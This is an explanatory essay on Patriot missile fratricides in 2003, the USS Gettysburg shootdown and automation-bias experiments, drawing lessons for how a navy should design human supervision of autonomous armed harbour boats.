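US Central Command judged the crew more leniently. Its investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two accounts are compatible, since a crew that follows bad procedures can still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted to check targets again before Patriot fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the rest of the system in automatic mode (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). On 2 April a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the system was still in automatic mode,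 the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Accounts of this second shootdown differ. A 2004 Washington Post report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes a Central Command finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for a missile. Hawley's own 2007 report also describes the jet as misclassified. The difference matters for prevention because better classification might correct a wrong label on a real aircraft, whereas the surest way to expose a false track, which has no aircraft behind it, is to check with a radar that the interference doesn't affect.

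### What the investigators found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted a third fratricide incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. The board considered Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles because it engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, but identified three shortfalls. The IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships did not share their information well, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved only nine engagements of enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

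Patriot's two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties amount to about one in 20,000. Yet they made up two of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%, because there were so few real targets. A navy that judged its harbour boats only by the share of friendly vessels they spare could miss the same problem.

Hawley traced the crews' reliance on the machine to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training and procedures did not reflect these warnings. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of set drills, so crews who were good at routines believed they were ready for combat. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the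 Army acknowledged that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills operators needed to keep track of all aircraft.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had described the dangers of such automation in a 1992 working paper, and an Army investigator told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The investigator was judging with hindsight, but it is hard to call the failures unforeseeable when Hawley wrote the paper years before them.

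The Defense Science Board and Hawley both recommended giving operators more control and training them better. The Army changed its software and added a level of oversight, but in a 2006 test Hawley's team still saw fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network connections. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

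Patriot's computer classified targets by rules that people had written, not by learning, so the shootdowns are no evidence of how neural networks behave. They are still relevant to learning systems as evidence about people who supervise a machine that is nearly always right. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that once the assumptions behind Patriot's automatic operation no longer applied, its crews were unable to question what the sensors showed them. The same could happen in winter to a harbour operator whose boats were trained on summer traffic.

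Parts of the problem would be harder with a system that learns. RAF investigators could examine Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile and conclude that they were too broad, but a learned controller has no written criteria. Operators also come to know from experience which mistakes a machine tends to make, but retraining can replace those mistakes with new ones.

A more recent case shows the risk of relying on human approval alone. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the first missile hit, forcing the jet's crew to eject, and the second missed. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over and did not know about a malfunction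 in the ship's IFF system, which made the jets appear as unknown contacts although other data suggested they were friendly. US Fleet Forces Command blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake strongly enough.

Gettysburg had a full combat information centre, the kind of team Hawley described as a model for improving Patriot's command posts. Having more people didn't help when they shared the same wrong picture of the situation. The harbour navy should therefore include known faults in every handover and display them on the console until someone repairs them.

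### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than the evidence justifies. People may miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or follow bad advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using 80 students in a simulated flight task. When a computer aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed 59% of such events, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. The students were not trained operators, but the gap in detection was large, and the aid was usually right, as a good weapon's software would be.

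In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. Because the researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, with nobody's life at stake. Still, the result is a reason to test operators after a short introductory course, because a little familiarity may increase their trust more than it improves their judgment.

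Training in AI doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave diagnostic cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received correct advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial was small and took place in medicine, where people have minutes to think about each case, so an operator with 16 seconds has less chance to catch an error.

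A machine's reliability can also make its rare failures harder to handle. Puscas describes research showing that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need to take over when it fails. She adds that people cannot constantly monitor a system that seldom needs them. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described the work of a Patriot crew as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

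### Changing the display, the workload and the training

A display can help operators by showing how uncertain the software is. According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot's control station presented the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for a ballistic missile looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a display that shows the software's confidence in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with advice from an aid based on a neural network. The 15 who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls than the 15 who knew only its overall reliability, and they were more likely to change their response when the first one didn't work.

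The benefit depends on an accurate confidence figure, and an adversarial patch can make that figure misleading. The harbour display should also show information that doesn't come from the network, such as which sensors detected the contact, how old the readings are and whether they match the shore radar data.

A poor display can mislead even when the data are right. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that was climbing away from an airport. Puscas attributes the error partly to an overly complex display that gave the crew the impression the aircraft was descending towards them. If a display showed directly whether a contact was climbing or closing, operators would not have to work it out from a series of numbers. But many of the specialists she cites argue that a simple screen can hide complexity without reducing it, so simplifying the whole display does not always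 help.

Reducing the number of boats per operator is the most dependable remedy for overload, because it doesn't require the software to estimate its own reliability. It does require more operators, who may become bored on quiet nights. Puscas reports suggestions for keeping them engaged, such as asking them to search for particular objects or respond to prompts about the system's status. One expert she interviewed considered meaningful work the real solution. In the harbour, operators could identify unusual vessels or plan the next patrol, which would also help them understand the traffic better if they had to take over.

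Practice in taking over has to include unexpected faults. If a serious fault occurs once in 500 hours, an operator working six-hour shifts will meet one about every 83 shifts, too rarely to learn from experience. The Defense Science Board recommended training with confusing scenarios and surprises. The navy could insert simulated faults into exercises and measure how long operators take to notice them, how often they choose the right response and how often they intervene when nothing is wrong. Hawley warns that the extreme situations in which a person's skill matters most are hard to reproduce in a simulator, so a good score in training doesn't guarantee a good response in an attack.

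Requiring operators to give a reason before they can dismiss an alarm may keep them from automatically agreeing with the system. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested related methods in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 people, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the AI's advice or ask to see it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the study doesn't show how the methods would work under attack.

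The console should ask for a reason when an operator approves a shot or dismisses a warning, but never when the operator presses "stop". Typing an explanation could use up half of a 16-second decision. Choosing from a short list, such as "second sensor agrees" or "lookout confirms", would be quicker. Operators may learn to press the first choice every time, so supervisors should compare the reasons with the recorded data afterwards.

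The navy has to build most of these features in before the boats enter service. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that fielding a weapon largely fixes the conditions for meaningful oversight. This is true of sensors, interlocks and independent radio links, although a commander can still change the number of boats per operator overnight. *Machine Failing* (2024) finds that accidents are more likely when developers wait until final testing to get feedback from operators, because it is then too late to change the basic design. Operators should test the console with recorded traffic while the developers can still rebuild it. The navy also needs sound habits for using the finished weapon. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis system and observes that organisations can use the same technology in very different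 ways.

### What to do on suspicion

The navy should decide the order of the steps before a patrol, so that operators don't have to work out a response during an emergency. If a collision is seconds away, the operator should press "stop" at once. Otherwise, the operator should restrict the weapons first.

Locking the gun prevents the harm that is hardest to undo, and the group loses little if the suspicion is wrong. The rule of three bad responses in 50 would falsely flag a boat about once in 12 patrols. If the operator locked that boat's gun for five minutes each time, the group would lose the use of one gun for five minutes in about 450 boat-hours. Like the stop order, the lock should bypass the network. If all the boats could share the fault, the operator should lock all six guns.

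The second Patriot shootdown shows how such a restriction can fail. Standby stopped the launchers from firing but left the system in automatic mode, so it would fire as soon as they became ready. On the harbour boats, locking the gun should therefore cancel every earlier approval. Unlocking it should restore only the ability to fire, and each shot should need a new approval. The console's wording should also be unambiguous, because the officer who gave the "ready" order meant to prepare the launchers, but the order allowed the machine to fire.

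With the guns locked, the operator can confirm the problem by checking the shore radar, sending a test order over a separate radio or asking the patrol boat's crew to look. Whichever channel the operator uses has to be independent of the suspected fault. The Tornado battery could not make such a check because it was cut off from its headquarters. The operator should also warn the pilot launch and the ferries without waiting for confirmation.

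If the check confirms the fault, or nobody can complete it within a set time, the operator should recall the boat. A recall needs more care than a halt because the boat has to travel past other vessels. If its position is uncertain, it should hold still until a crewed boat can tow it in. If an enemy may control the command link, the operator should use the separate stop key first. Recalling all six boats together would leave the harbour unguarded, so the navy needs a patrol boat ready to replace them.

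The last step is to preserve the logs before anyone restarts or updates the boat. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exactly why the Patriot incidents happened. A useful record for the harbour controller takes little space, since storing 60 inputs and four outputs ten times a second, at four bytes per number, produces about 9 megabytes an hour, or 55 for a six-hour patrol. Camera images need far more space, but the boat could keep only those from the minutes around each warning. Investigators also need the version of the weights, every order and its tag, each intervention by the safety monitor, and a recording of the operator's screen. All the clocks must agree, or investigators may not be able to tell whether the boat turned before or after the order.

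### When supervision is too slow

Critics of close supervision argue that a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. A UK government concept note of May 2024 claims that military operations already produce more data, and faster, than people can process when making decisions. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once requires a high level of automation. Operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed and let missiles through.

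How much a delay matters depends on the threat. If an operator takes ten seconds to approve a shot, an intruder moving at 20 metres a second comes 200 metres closer, which is acceptable when radar detects it at 3 kilometres. A missile moving at 1,000 metres a second covers 10 kilometres in the same time, and there may be no second chance to intercept it.

The choice between automatic fire and human approval also depends on how many friendly craft are nearby. Suppose an automatic system shoots down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 sorties, while human approval prevents all such errors but lets one enemy missile in ten through. In a war with 40,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, automatic fire would destroy two friendly aircraft, and approval would let through about one missile. Which is worse depends on what the missile would hit. In an attack by 200 missiles with 500 friendly sorties,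 approval would let 20 missiles through to prevent an average loss of 0.025 aircraft, so automatic fire would clearly be better. These examples overstate the benefit of human approval by assuming it prevents all such errors, since people made the decision when the Gettysburg shot down a friendly aircraft.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often too little time to ask. Patriot did not fire again during that war, and no more ballistic missiles arrived. The restriction did no harm, but because it was never tested, this does not show whether it was workable.

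Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, and its crews had few ways to influence its decisions. When several fast craft attack together, the harbour navy could let a commander authorise automatic fire for only ten minutes and in one sector, after the port has cleared it of ferries and the pilot launch. The permission would expire by itself, and the operator could end it earlier. Clearing the sector removes most of the vessels that the boats could hit by mistake, which improves safety more than asking one person to check six targets in 16 seconds each. During those ten minutes, the navy should still treat the boats as fully automatic weapons and authorise only what they have passed tests to do unaided.
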